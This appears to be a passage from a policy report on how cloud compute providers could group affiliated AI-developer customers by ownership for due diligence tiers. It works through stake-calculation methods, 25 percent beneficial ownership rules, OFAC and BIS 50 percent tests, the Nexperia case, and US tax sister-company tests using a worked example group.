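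The UK register of "people with significant control" is still open to anyone. Since 18 November 2025 the people on it have had to prove their identity, and Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) put compliance at around 90 percent of live companies a year later. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) puts it at 85.55 percent of the individual appointments due. The check makes it harder to invent an owner, but it doesn't establish that X owns 55 percent of P rather than 80 percent, or that she isn't holding the shares for someone else.

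The ownership data also has gaps. *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) is a study for Open Ownership and the Tax Justice Network, which both promote ownership transparency. According to the Tax Justice Network, about 20 percent of the entities had no individual owner on record, and one had 18 intermediary companies and no person at all. Some of these gaps are lawful. The company-data firm Kyckr notes that a company owned by another UK company may list only that company, so A's entry could name P, and the provider would have to open P's entry to find X. Old records also need removing. Open Ownership says that filtering out inactive entities cut the number of entities in the study by 32 percent, and filtering out ended relationships cut the number of ownership links by 11 percent.

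The UK register records stakes in bands, so a provider can't use it to calculate exact indirect stakes. If the group were British, P's 60 percent of A would appear as "more than 50 but less than 75 percent" and A's 45 percent of B as "more than 25 but not more than 50". Multiplying the ends of those bands puts P's stake in B through A anywhere between 12.5 and 37.5 percent, so the provider couldn't tell whether it reaches 25. P's 49 percent of C and 26 percent of D would fall into the same band, although P could outvote everyone else in C and could be outvoted by a single shareholder in D. The Tax Justice Network (2025) recommends exact values and lower disclosure thresholds.

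For these reasons the customer's own declaration has to be the main source, with registers as a check. Britain's money-laundering rules already bar banks from relying on the register alone. The declaration should come with the kind of documents that Belgium keeps from outsiders, such as the share register, the articles of association and any shareholders' agreement. These can reveal voting pacts and rights to appoint directors that don't show up in an ownership percentage, but they would still miss secret arrangements. The EU regulation will require nominees (people who hold shares or directorships on someone else's instructions) to disclose whom they act for, but a nominee set on hiding the true owner may not comply.

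### Two ways to calculate an indirect stake

P owns part of B directly and part through A. The multiplication method multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds the chains together:

- through A: 60 percent × 45 percent = 27 percent
- directly: 10 percent
- total: 37 percent

The level-by-level method first checks whether P's stake in A meets a threshold, here more than half. If it does, A's shares in B count as P's own:

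- through A: 45 percent
- directly: 10 percent
- total: 55 percent

The 37 percent figure measures P's share of B's profits. If B paid out a profit of $100 and every company passed on its share, P would receive $37. The 55 percent figure measures the votes P can direct when B's shareholders elect a board. Because P owns 60 percent of A, it chooses A's board, which casts all of A's votes in B. The outside investors who own the other 40 percent of A receive their share of the money but have no say in how A votes.

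Some rules multiply stakes down the ownership chain, while others test each level separately. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, works level by level. In its example, a sanctioned person owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, and OFAC treats the second company as 50 percent owned by that person. Multiplication would give 25 percent. According to Deloitte Legal, German practice on beneficial owners does not permit multiplication and requires more than 50 percent at each level. The new EU regulation multiplies to find an owner's interest but works level by level to find who has control, with a further rule for chains that contain both. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls the use of multiplication a significant change that will identify different owners in multi-layered groups.

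The older EU directive did not say how to calculate indirect stakes. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which of three approaches was right: multiplying the stakes along the chain, following every link above 25 percent, or looking for someone with more than 50 percent of a company that itself holds more than 25 percent. The authority's page still lists the question as "under review". The firm argued against multiplying because it makes disclosure easy to avoid. In its example, a chain of four links of 100, 100, 50 and 50 percent leaves the person at the top with exactly 25 percent, when the directive requires more than 25 percent, "although, here, real control is obvious". That overstates the case, because the holder of exactly half the votes can block decisions but can't force them through. The person would have control with one more vote at each of the two lower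 levels.

The level-by-level method has its own weakness, which is that its result can jump when a stake crosses 50 percent. If P sold 11 points of its stake in A, it would hold 49 percent, A's shares would stop counting, and P's stake in B would drop from 55 to 10 percent. By multiplication it would fall only from 37 to about 32 percent. The method can also miss a stake that multiplication counts. If C owned 60 percent of another lab, P's stake in that lab would be 29.4 percent by multiplication but zero level by level, because P is one point short of owning half of C. Yet P could probably choose C's board every year, since nobody else has more than 1 percent. A provider should therefore record the percentage for each link, not just the total, so that it can calculate the stake both ways.

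### Long chains and loops

Multiplication becomes less useful the longer the chain is. Bebchuk and colleagues work this out for a pyramid, in which one person controls a company that controls a second, and so on down. If the controller's share at each of *n* levels is s₁, s₂ and so on, her share of the bottom company's economic value is

α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

She needs just over half at each level to keep formal control, so α can be as low as about 0.5ⁿ. It can fall to about 25 percent with two levels, 12.5 percent with three and 3 percent with five, and adding more levels can bring it as close to zero as she likes. A provider that multiplies the stakes will therefore calculate a smaller holding with each added level, even though she still chooses the company's board. A provider that checks each level separately will find a majority stake at every step.

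Someone might build a chain like this for tax reasons or to raise outside money at each level, without considering a compute threshold. Bebchuk and colleagues cite a worldwide ownership survey that found pyramids to be the most common way of controlling a company with a minority of its equity.

Companies in a group can also own shares in each other, which puts a loop in the chart. Suppose two companies each own 41 percent of the other, and a founder owns 10 percent of each. Her share of the value of each company, *x*, is her own 10 percent plus 41 percent of her share of the other, so *x* = 0.10 + 0.41*x*, which gives 16.9 percent. But if she runs both companies, she directs 51 percent of the votes in each and nobody can remove her. A provider that applies the level-by-level method from the top down will miss this, because it will find that she owns 10 percent of each company and stop there.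 The provider has to assume that she controls both companies, add up the votes she would then direct, and check whether they exceed half in each.

### Starting from P or from X

In the example, P is the top company and X is the person above it. If the provider starts from P, the chart includes A, B, C and D but not F, because neither P nor F owns shares in the other. Starting from X adds F, because X owns all of it.

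Counting F can decide the tier. P, A and B together rent 750 chips, or 11,874,000 TPP, which is eight chips short of the threshold. Adding F's 150 chips brings the total to 14,248,800 TPP, above the threshold. Export officers applying the headquarters test look for an "ultimate parent" that is a company, so someone who used that approach here would stop at P and leave out F.

The starting point also changes the percentages, as the table shows. The level-by-level columns use a threshold of more than half.

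| Firm | H100s rented | P's stake by multiplication | P's stake level by level | X's stake by multiplication | X's stake level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | – | – | 55% | 55% |
| A | 250 | 60% | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| B | 200 | 37% | 55% | 20.35% | 55% |
| C | 300 | 49% | 49% | 26.95% | 49% |
| D | 200 | 26% | 26% | 14.3% | 26% |
| F | 150 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If a provider starts multiplying from X to include F, it adds a link to every chain below P, and all of X's other stakes shrink. Her stake in B falls to 20.35 percent. Working level by level avoids this, because X has more than half of P, so everything P holds counts as hers.

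Starting the chart from people takes more work. Companies have registration numbers, but two founders can share a name, so the provider needs at least a date of birth to tell whether the X who owns F is the same X who owns P. The chart must also include every owner at the top. If one investor held the other 45 percent of P and owned a lab of her own, she would belong on the chart even if the provider later decided not to count her lab with P.

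Family relationships are even harder to chart. The EU regulation lists them among the possible means of control, but they don't appear as percentages. If X transferred F to her brother and kept running it, a chart of shareholdings would show two unconnected groups. The provider could ask about relatives, but would mostly have to trust the answers.

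## Applying the 25 percent beneficial ownership test

A compute provider with a finished ownership chart can search it for 25 percent owners much as a bank would. The provider must then add a rule for grouping accounts based on those owners, which is the harder step.

### Where the figure comes from

The figure spread through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to make sure that their authorities can get accurate, up-to-date information on companies' true owners. FATF tightened the recommendation in March 2022 and published *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) to help countries carry it out.

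FATF originally offered 25 percent only as an example. According to Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, many countries mistook it for a recommendation. FATF's later consultation draft described 25 percent as a maximum, which would let countries set a lower threshold.

A 25 percent stake does not necessarily give its holder power over a company, since the other shareholders can outvote that holder three to one. This hardly matters for FATF's purpose, because investigators want the names of everyone who might be keeping money in a company, whether or not they run it.

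### The US rule for banks

The US rule dates from 2016. Until then banks did not have to know who owned or controlled their corporate customers, and according to FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), criminals and kleptocrats could use the financial system anonymously as a result. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that writes these rules.) The current text, 31 CFR 1010.230, is online as eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*. It has two limbs:

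- Under the ownership limb, the bank identifies each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the customer's equity.
- Under the control limb, it identifies one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the customer, such as the chief executive, the treasurer or a vice president.

If nobody owns 25 percent, the bank records no one under the ownership test but must still record a manager. A customer therefore has between one and five beneficial owners, according to the FFIEC examiners' manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers used the same 25 percent threshold.

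A provider that copies the rule will have to deal with some of its details. The ownership test counts equity, so a founder with 10 percent of the shares and 52.6 percent of the votes does not meet it. The rule also gives no formula for calculating indirect stakes. If a trust owns 25 percent or more, the trustee is the beneficial owner, so one professional trustee could be listed on the forms of companies that belong to three unconnected families.

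The exemptions cause more trouble, and a compute rule should leave out the one for companies with securities registered under US securities law. If such a company owns 25 percent of a bank's customer, the bank need not look for an individual behind that stake. Banks probably lose little by this, since these companies already publish the names of their large shareholders. But if P were listed in New York and the provider copied the exemption, the provider would have no owner to record for P or for anything held through P, and X's name would appear only beside F.

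Banks also do not check that a named person owns the stake listed on the form. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* distinguishes verifying someone's identity from establishing that she owns or controls the company. A bank may rely on what the customer says about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US law has two separate sets of ownership duties, and both have changed. One required companies to report their owners to the government. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) narrowed that duty in March 2025, and the final rule of August 2026 ended it permanently for US companies. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October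 2026 to overturn both rules, and that they also object to the planned deletion of reports already filed. If the states won, compute providers would gain little directly, because the reports were never public.

The other duty, on banks, still stands, but FinCEN has made it lighter. Banks used to have to identify a corporate customer's owners again each time it opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement on 13 February 2026, according to its *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. Banks now have to identify owners when a customer opens its first account, when they learn of facts that cast doubt on earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it.

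A proposal announced on 17 November 2026 would write this relief into the regulation. The National Law Review reports that both limbs of the test would stay as they are. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and the proposal is separate from a broader revision that Congress ordered in the Corporate Transparency Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). FinCEN was due to propose that revision by 1 January 2025 but had not done so by March 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). In early December 2026, the US bank threshold was still 25 percent and the broader revision was still overdue.

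The February relief suits banks, which monitor a customer's transactions after the first check. Compute providers should be more cautious about copying it, because a customer's ownership matters to its tier when its use grows, which may be years after it opened the account.

### The EU version

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from 10 July 2027, sets the threshold at 25 percent or more of the shares, the voting rights or another ownership interest, such as a right to profits. The founder with 10 percent of the shares therefore qualifies through her votes. The older EU rule set the threshold above 25 percent, as KG Legal notes. The change raises the maximum number of people who can qualify through their shares from three to four, because four people can each hold exactly 25 percent.

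Companies normally find indirect interests by multiplication. They must also look for control, even if they have already found owners above 25 percent.

The Commission may also lower the threshold for categories of company that member states identify as having a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. By 10 July 2029 it must assess these categories and set a lower threshold where it thinks one is appropriate. The lower threshold is normally at most 15 percent, but the Commission can set it between 15 and 25 percent if it judges that more proportionate. KG Legal gives mining as an example of a high-risk sector. AI developers could qualify only if they posed such a risk, so a lower threshold based on concern about what they train would need a separate rule.

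### From names to groups

The US rule comes closest to grouping affiliated firms with a remark in the Federal Register (2016), where FinCEN told banks to use ownership information when they add up cash transactions for reports on sums over $10,000. For other purposes, a bank can know that one person owns six firms and still keep a separate file on each.

The simplest addition is to merge two accounts if the same owner has at least 25 percent of both. Under both the US and EU definitions a beneficial owner is an individual, so P could be the shared owner only if the new rule counted companies as owners. The rule should also treat every account holder as the full owner of itself. Without that provision, a literal reading would merge A, B, C and D because P is their common owner, but leave P outside with its 300 chips because it owns no shares in itself.

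With those points settled, the example group gives two different answers at 25 percent:

- Counting P's stakes by multiplication, P, A, B, C and D merge. They rent 1,250 chips, or 19,790,000 TPP.
- Counting X's stakes by multiplication, P, A, C and F merge. They rent 1,000 chips, or 15,832,000 TPP.

Both totals are above 12,000,000 TPP, so P, A and C get the full check either way. For the other firms, it depends on whether the test starts from P or X. Starting from P leaves out F. Starting from X leaves out D, where another shareholder holds 74 percent and P can't win a vote, but it also leaves out B, even though X can direct 55 percent of B's votes.

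### One firm in several customers

A firm can have four 25 percent owners at once, and then the merging rule places it in four customers. Suppose four AI companies each own a quarter of a joint research lab, and all five firms rent 300 H100s. The provider could handle the lab's chips in three ways:

- If it adds the lab's 300 chips to each owner's total, each owner has 600 chips, or 9,499,200 TPP.
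- If it divides the lab's chips by stake, each owner has 375 chips, or 5,937,000 TPP.
- If it merges everyone who is linked to the lab, the five firms become one customer with 1,500 chips, or 23,748,000 TPP.

None of the five crosses the threshold under the first two methods, but all five do under the third. The 25 percent figure is no reason to prefer one method over another, since it was meant only to identify beneficial owners.

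The third method also merges firms with no owner in common, because sharing an owner is not a transitive relation. Suppose one investor holds the 45 percent of P that X does not own, and also owns a lab. X links F to P, and the investor links P to her lab. If the provider follows both links, F and the lab become one customer, although nobody owns a share of both.

A provider can avoid these chains by giving up on groups and keeping one total per owner. Let *c* be the number of chips a firm rents. For each owner *i*,

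S*ᵢ* = the sum of *c* over all firms in which *i* holds at least 25 percent

Each firm then goes into the tier for the largest S*ᵢ* among its owners, counting itself as an owner. In the joint-lab example, each owner's total is 600 chips, so the lab stays in the lower tier. X's total of 1,000 determines F's tier, and the investor's lab no longer affects it. This method works for tiers but not for an allowance like the yearly one in the AI Diffusion Rule, because each firm that shares an allowance must belong to only one group.

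Totaling chips per owner also doesn't help when one investor holds a stake in every firm. Suppose an investor buys 25 percent of five rival AI labs, each run by a founder who keeps the other 75 percent. Each lab rents 200 chips, or 3,166,400 TPP. The investor's total is 1,000 chips, so each lab moves into the upper tier because of the chips the others rent. Yet the founders can outvote the investor every time, and she may have no say in any training run.

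### What the control limb adds

The control limb of the US test identifies a person even when the ownership limb identifies no one. A nonprofit lab has no owners, and for most nonprofits only the control limb applies. A company with thousands of small shareholders has no 25 percent holder, but its chief executive can be named under the control limb. A rule that merged accounts based on the control limb would combine two accounts that name the same manager.

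In the example, suppose X manages B day to day, as she does P and F. If B names her under the control limb, it joins the group already formed by multiplying her stakes, and the total rises from 1,000 chips to 1,200, or 18,998,400 TPP. If B names its treasurer instead, it stays out of the group. Either answer is truthful, because B has to name only one person under this limb and a treasurer can qualify. The definition Egan and Heim quoted was wider, covering any individual with substantial control.

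A provider can close part of this gap while staying within banking practice. US banks may identify additional people where the risk justifies it, so a provider could ask for all the senior managers instead of one. It would have to treat matches with care, because several small startups might share a part-time finance chief who knows nothing about their models, and merging accounts on any matching name would count them as one customer. A shared chief executive is much better evidence that firms are affiliated.

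The EU regulation defines control far more broadly. Under Article 53, control is the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions within the company. Holding half the shares or votes plus one is enough, as is having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or holding "relevant" veto rights attached to shares. Depending on the situation, control may also come from informal agreements, family ties or nominees.

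Article 54 deals with chains that combine control at one level with a smaller holding at another. On its wording, anyone who controls a company that directly holds at least 25 percent of a customer is a beneficial owner of that customer, whatever the multiplied percentage. X controls P with 55 percent and, through P, also controls A. A owns 45 percent of B, while P owns 49 percent of C and 26 percent of D, so X is a beneficial owner of B, C and D. Counting F, all six firms merge into one group with 1,400 chips, or 22,164,800 TPP. A provider that copied only the multiplication in Article 52 would get a smaller group of four.

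The same article can also make X a beneficial owner when her multiplied stake is below 25 percent. If she owned 40 percent of P instead of 55, her multiplied stake in A would be 24 percent. She would still be a beneficial owner of A, because P controls A and she owns more than 25 percent of P.

This reading brings B into the group, which multiplying the stakes did not do, but it also brings in D. The 74 percent shareholder is a beneficial owner of D too, and she is the one who can choose its board. Both names are useful to an anti-money-laundering investigator, but a provider that merges firms on either name would count D's 200 chips with X's firms and also with anything else the 74 percent shareholder owns. The provider should therefore record whether each name comes from ownership or control.

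The EU test does little to keep the five rival labs separate either. If the investor were a fund with hundreds of small backers, there might be nobody who owns 25 percent of it. But under Article 61, a person who can define or influence a fund's investment policy is one of its beneficial owners. If the fund's manager also controls the fund, Article 54 seems to make him a beneficial owner of all five labs, even if he has none of his own money in them.

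### Lower thresholds

X's multiplied stake of 20.35 percent in B is an argument for a lower threshold, as are the FATF draft, which treated 25 percent as a ceiling, and the Commission's power to lower the threshold to 15 percent. The next table shows how the example group is treated at three thresholds if the provider multiplies X's stakes. The last column gives the largest number of people who could each hold that percentage of one firm's shares.

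| Threshold | Firms merged through X | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Most holders per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | P, A, C, F | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | 4 |
| 15 percent | P, A, B, C, F | 1,200 | 18,998,400 | 6 |
| 10 percent | P, A, B, C, D, F | 1,400 | 22,164,800 | 10 |

With a 15 percent threshold, B joins and D stays out, which looks very good but is luck. X's multiplied stake in D is 14.3 percent. If she owned 58 percent of P instead of 55, it would be 15.08 percent and D would join, even though D's 74 percent shareholder would still outvote P on everything.

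Lowering the threshold also has limited effect on long ownership chains. Someone who owns a company through a chain of three bare majorities has a stake of about 12.5 percent, which a 10 percent threshold catches but a 15 percent threshold misses. A fourth bare majority reduces the stake to about 6.25 percent, below both thresholds. Someone who chooses her stakes to avoid the rule can keep them just under any threshold.

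The main objection is false merges. Venture funds commonly take 10 to 20 percent of the startups they back. Suppose one person wholly owns a fund with 10 percent of twenty AI startups, each renting 40 chips. Each startup uses 633,280 TPP, about a twentieth of the threshold. Combined through the fund's owner, they use 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP, and all twenty would face full checks because they share a backer.

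The other objection is cost. Small US banks find the existing duty too heavy, and TCM Bank's *FinCEN relaxes certain beneficial owner requirements* (2026) reports that the community bankers' association wants FinCEN to withdraw it altogether. FinCEN has also told banks that they can deal with heightened risk by other means, such as monitoring the account more closely or asking what activity to expect on it. Compute providers are even better placed to do this, because they can see how many chips a customer uses every hour.

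The cost argument is weaker for compute, though. A provider has to record small stakes anyway to calculate indirect ones, so it already has the data for a 10 percent threshold. It can also use one threshold for reviewing accounts and another for merging them. It would first add up the chips of all the firms in which the same owner holds 10 percent or more. If no total reaches the tier, it can leave the accounts as they are, unless it suspects control without shares. In the example the total is 1,400 chips, so the provider has a reason to review B and D, and it could settle both cases by finding out who elects their boards.

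## Applying the 50 percent aggregate test

A company can have four owners with 25 percent each but only two with 50 percent, so a 50 percent threshold avoids many of the overlaps that arise under the 25 percent test. The best-known 50 percent test, however, is an aggregate test, which adds up the stakes of several owners and compares the total with 50 percent. US sanctions and export controls can use this test because the government publishes lists of the people and companies whose stakes count. A compute provider that adopts the test needs a substitute for those lists.

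### The Treasury's rule

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, names blocked persons. Americans must freeze their property and generally may not do business with them. Many blocked persons own companies that OFAC has never named. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends these restrictions to any company in which one or more blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly.

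OFAC began adding blocked persons' stakes together in August 2014. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014) pointed out the day after the change that OFAC had previously counted only what a single blocked person owned. If two blocked persons each owned 30 percent of a company, it used to fall outside the ban, but their combined 60 percent now brings it in. This is true even if the two have never met, because OFAC wants to keep money from both of them, and more than half of the company's profits would go to one or the other.

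Because OFAC works level by level, shares held through another company count only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. This also settles structures more complicated than a single chain. Suppose that Z is a blocked person:

- Z owns 50 percent of two companies, and each of them owns 25 percent of a lab. Both stakes count in full and make 50 percent, so the ban covers the lab.
- Z owns 50 percent of a company that owns 40 percent of the lab, and she holds another 10 percent of the lab herself. The total is again 50 percent, and the ban covers the lab.
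- Z owns 50 percent of one company and 25 percent of another, and each owns 25 percent of the lab. Only the first company's stake counts, so the lab is outside the ban.
- Z owns 25 percent of two companies that each own half of the lab. Neither company's stake counts, so the lab is outside the ban.

Multiplying the ownership percentages gives Z 25 percent of the lab in both the first and last cases, but the rule produces opposite results. She may not control the lab even in the first case, because she has only half of the votes at each level.

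The rule also does not cover everything Z controls. If she owned 30 percent of a company and could appoint its whole board under a contract, the ban would not apply automatically. OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may name them later or take enforcement action. A few sanctions programs cover some companies because of control as well as ownership. In 2014, these included the programs on Cuba and Sudan.

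The 2014 guidance also refers to a 50 percent "interest" without distinguishing shares from votes, so a provider would have to choose which to count. The founder with 10 percent of the shares and 52.6 percent of the votes is an owner under the test only if the provider counts votes.

### The export-control version

Until September 2025, BIS applied Entity List restrictions only to the company it had named and to any branch in the same country that was not a separate legal entity. A separately incorporated subsidiary was free to buy until BIS named it too.

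Listing subsidiaries by name could be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, on the Entity List in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, until March 2025. For those two years, the subsidiaries could buy many American products without the license their parent needed, as long as they did not pass the products on. BIS also complained that listed companies could create new firms faster than officials could name them.

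The BIS 50 percent test, known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It counts owners that are on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, or blocked under certain sanctions programs. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods it could not check, because their subsidiaries may not have the same problem.

Even this rule would probably have missed Inspur's best-known subsidiary. Inspur Electronic Information, which builds the group's servers, trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, and Inspur Group owned only about a third of it. BIS could reach such a company only by naming it, which the rule allows even when ownership is below 50 percent. BIS also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. Export controls have a committee that can add companies below the 50 percent line, but a compute provider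 has no such committee.

The preamble gives an example with two listed owners. Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 percent. Exporters need a license to send A anything subject to the regulations, and BIS presumes it will deny the application. B's terms are milder. Together they own half of C, so C is restricted on A's terms. A's terms would still apply if the stakes were reversed and A held only 15 percent. If C owned half of a Company D, D would face the same terms. A compute rule could similarly place a firm with links to two groups in the stricter of their tiers.

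The BIS rule also covers cases where the exporter can't determine the percentage. Under a new warning sign called Red Flag 29, an exporter who knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner has a duty to determine the size of the stake. If that proves impossible, the exporter must get a license where the owner would need one, unless an exception applies. Liability is strict, so an exporter who never learned of the owner can still be in violation, although ignorance may reduce the penalty. Red Flag 29 may be the most useful part of the rule for compute. A provider could assume that any corporate shareholder whose stake the customer won't disclose meets the threshold, which would give customers a reason to disclose it.

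Below 50 percent ownership, BIS treats a significant minority stake or a shared board member as a warning sign that calls for further checks, but neither triggers a license requirement by itself. For example, the rule does not automatically cover a company if a listed party appoints its directors but owns less than half of it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

The rule excludes US companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party. That fits a law about exports, since a sale inside the United States usually isn't an export. If a compute rule copied the exclusion, a group could put its second account in the name of an American subsidiary.

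It is hard to say how many companies the rule would add, because BIS published no count. It published only a forecast of 245 extra license applications a year and 35 extra requests from affiliates for an exemption. These figures are a poor guide to the number of firms because a listed group may have hundreds of subsidiaries that buy nothing American, and an exporter who expects a refusal may not apply.

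### Wingtech and Nexperia

The rule's effect was clearest at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese company Wingtech bought in 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but Nexperia could still buy under its own name. When the Affiliates Rule took effect, Nexperia became restricted too because Wingtech owned it.

The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia in the same week, citing risks to Europe's technological security. The timing alone does not prove that the American rule was the reason. China responded by restricting chip exports. According to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026), the Dutch government suspended its intervention that November, but court measures removing the Chinese managers and stripping Wingtech of most of its voting rights remained in force.

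In early November 2026, Wingtech was still an owner of Nexperia but no longer had an owner's power over it. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since further restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its management, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). If both companies rented AI chips, a provider applying the 50 percent test would count them as one customer, even though court-appointed officials now stand between Wingtech and Nexperia's decisions. This would be a false merge if Wingtech no longer directs Nexperia's work.

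A sale could again change whether the Affiliates Rule covers Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials will gauge interest in either a majority or a minority stake. If outside investors bought a majority, the rule would no longer cover Nexperia, assuming they were not listed themselves. If they bought a minority, Wingtech would keep at least half and Nexperia would be restricted whenever the rule was in force. Wingtech says the officials have also proposed leaving it the Chinese operations and giving outsiders the majority of the rest, in which case the rule would cover only the Chinese operations.

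### Suspended into January 2027

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. The suspension covered every change the rule had made, and those changes were to return automatically a year later (Federal Register, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States suspended the rule as part of a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

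In September 2026 the two countries extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension to match. It is slightly unclear whether the rule returns on 10 or 11 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) uses "through" 10 January in its summary but "until" 10 January in its section on dates. The first suspension also ran "until" its last day, 9 November 2026, with the rule due back on the 10th, which suggests a return on 11 January. The National Law Review gives 10 January. That day is a Sunday, so the difference will affect few shipments, but a careful exporter would use the earlier date.

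The rule was still suspended in early December 2026. The suspension could be extended again, since The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet in Florida that month. China had just extended its own pause on mineral export curbs but warned of countermeasures if Washington enforced its new chip rules.

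BIS suspended all the rule's changes, including those to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29, so Crowell & Moring's statement that the duty under Red Flag 29 applies regardless of the suspension is hard to reconcile with the text. Exporters still have to follow up other warning signs under the older guidance. OFAC's rule also continues to apply, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes, so an American compute provider already has to check whether blocked persons own half of a customer.

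The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is a reason for a compute rule to spell out its own test. If the compute rule defined an affiliate by reference to the Affiliates Rule, the definition would apply or lapse depending on the trade truce.

### Whose stakes to add

If a provider added up the stakes of all P's shareholders, the total would be 100 percent, as it would for any company. OFAC and BIS avoid this problem by counting only the stakes of listed owners. For ordinary customers, someone must decide whose stakes to add together.

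The simplest approach is to test one owner at a time, adding only the stakes that owner holds through different routes, as with P's direct 10 percent of B and A's 45 percent. This avoids having to decide whose stakes to add together, but it misses firms that a small group runs jointly. Suppose three founders each own a third of each of two AI labs. No founder has 50 percent of either lab, so under this test the labs have no common owner, even though the same three people elect both boards.

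Adding the stakes of all of a company's shareholders, however, goes too far, because adding is useful for compute only when the owners act together. In the example group, P has 49 percent of C and nobody else has more than 1 percent, so P and any holder with exactly 1 percent would have a combined stake of 50 percent. If both were on the Entity List, adding their stakes would serve BIS's purpose, since either might divert goods that C received. But if neither is listed and they have never spoken, their combined stake doesn't show who runs C.

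A provider could ask for voting agreements and add together the stakes of the owners who signed them. That would work for formal alliances, but three founders who trust each other may have no written agreement.

### The tax test for sister companies

US tax law has a way of choosing the owners without a list or evidence of an agreement. Congress wanted to stop people from splitting one business into several companies to collect the same tax benefit several times, which is close to what an AI group would do to stay in a lower due diligence tier. The test for sister companies looks for five or fewer people (individuals, estates or trusts) who own most of both companies. In its older form it has two conditions:

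- The people together own at least 80 percent of each company.
- Their overlapping ownership is more than 50 percent. For each person, only the smaller of the two stakes counts.

If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are person *i*'s percentages of the two companies, the second condition is

min(*a*₁, *b*₁) + min(*a*₂, *b*₂) + … > 50, for at most five people

Suppose the three founders own 40, 30 and 30 percent of the first lab and 30, 30 and 40 percent of the second. Together they own all of both labs, and their overlapping ownership is 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 percent, so the labs count as one group. If each lab rents 400 H100s, the group has 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP, and crosses the threshold.

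The overlap condition matters when the same people own both companies in very different proportions. If the founders held 45, 45 and 10 percent of the first lab but 10, 10 and 80 percent of the second, they would still own all of both, but the overlap would be only 30 percent and the labs would stay separate. That seems right, because the third founder can run the second lab alone and has little say in the first.

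The five-person limit keeps two listed companies from counting as sisters merely because they share thousands of small shareholders. After a spinoff, for instance, a parent and its former subsidiary have the same owners in the same proportions, but no five of them are likely to hold more than half of either company. The test would treat the two as separate unless a few large holders dominated both.

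The 80 percent condition fits compute badly because one person can control two firms without meeting it. In *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer* (1982), Arthur Vogel owned about 77 percent of a fertilizer company and held 87.5 percent of the votes in a popcorn company, so he could choose the board of both. The fertilizer company's other shareholder owned no part of the popcorn company, and the US Supreme Court therefore did not count that shareholder's stake toward the 80 percent. Vogel's 77 percent was not enough by itself, so the companies were not a group for tax purposes. In 2004 Congress dropped the condition for some purposes, including the corporate tax brackets, and kept it for others, such as employee benefit plans. A rule-maker concerned with control would have good reason to use the version without it.

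Two firms can also have a high overlap without cooperating. If three pension funds each own a third of both labs, the overlap is 100 percent, just as it would be with three founders holding equal shares, but the funds may leave all the research to each lab's staff. The test does work well for thinly spread investors. The venture fund with 10 percent of twenty startups creates an overlap of only 10 percent between any two of them, so its stakes alone would not merge them, although they did at a 10 percent threshold.

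### The example group at 50 percent

For the six firms, it is enough to test one owner at a time, using the level-by-level stakes already calculated. P's stake reaches 50 percent only in A and B, and X's stake reaches 50 percent in F.

| Starting point | Firms merged | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P, A, B | 750 | 11,874,000 | No, by 8 chips |
| X | P, A, B, F | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |

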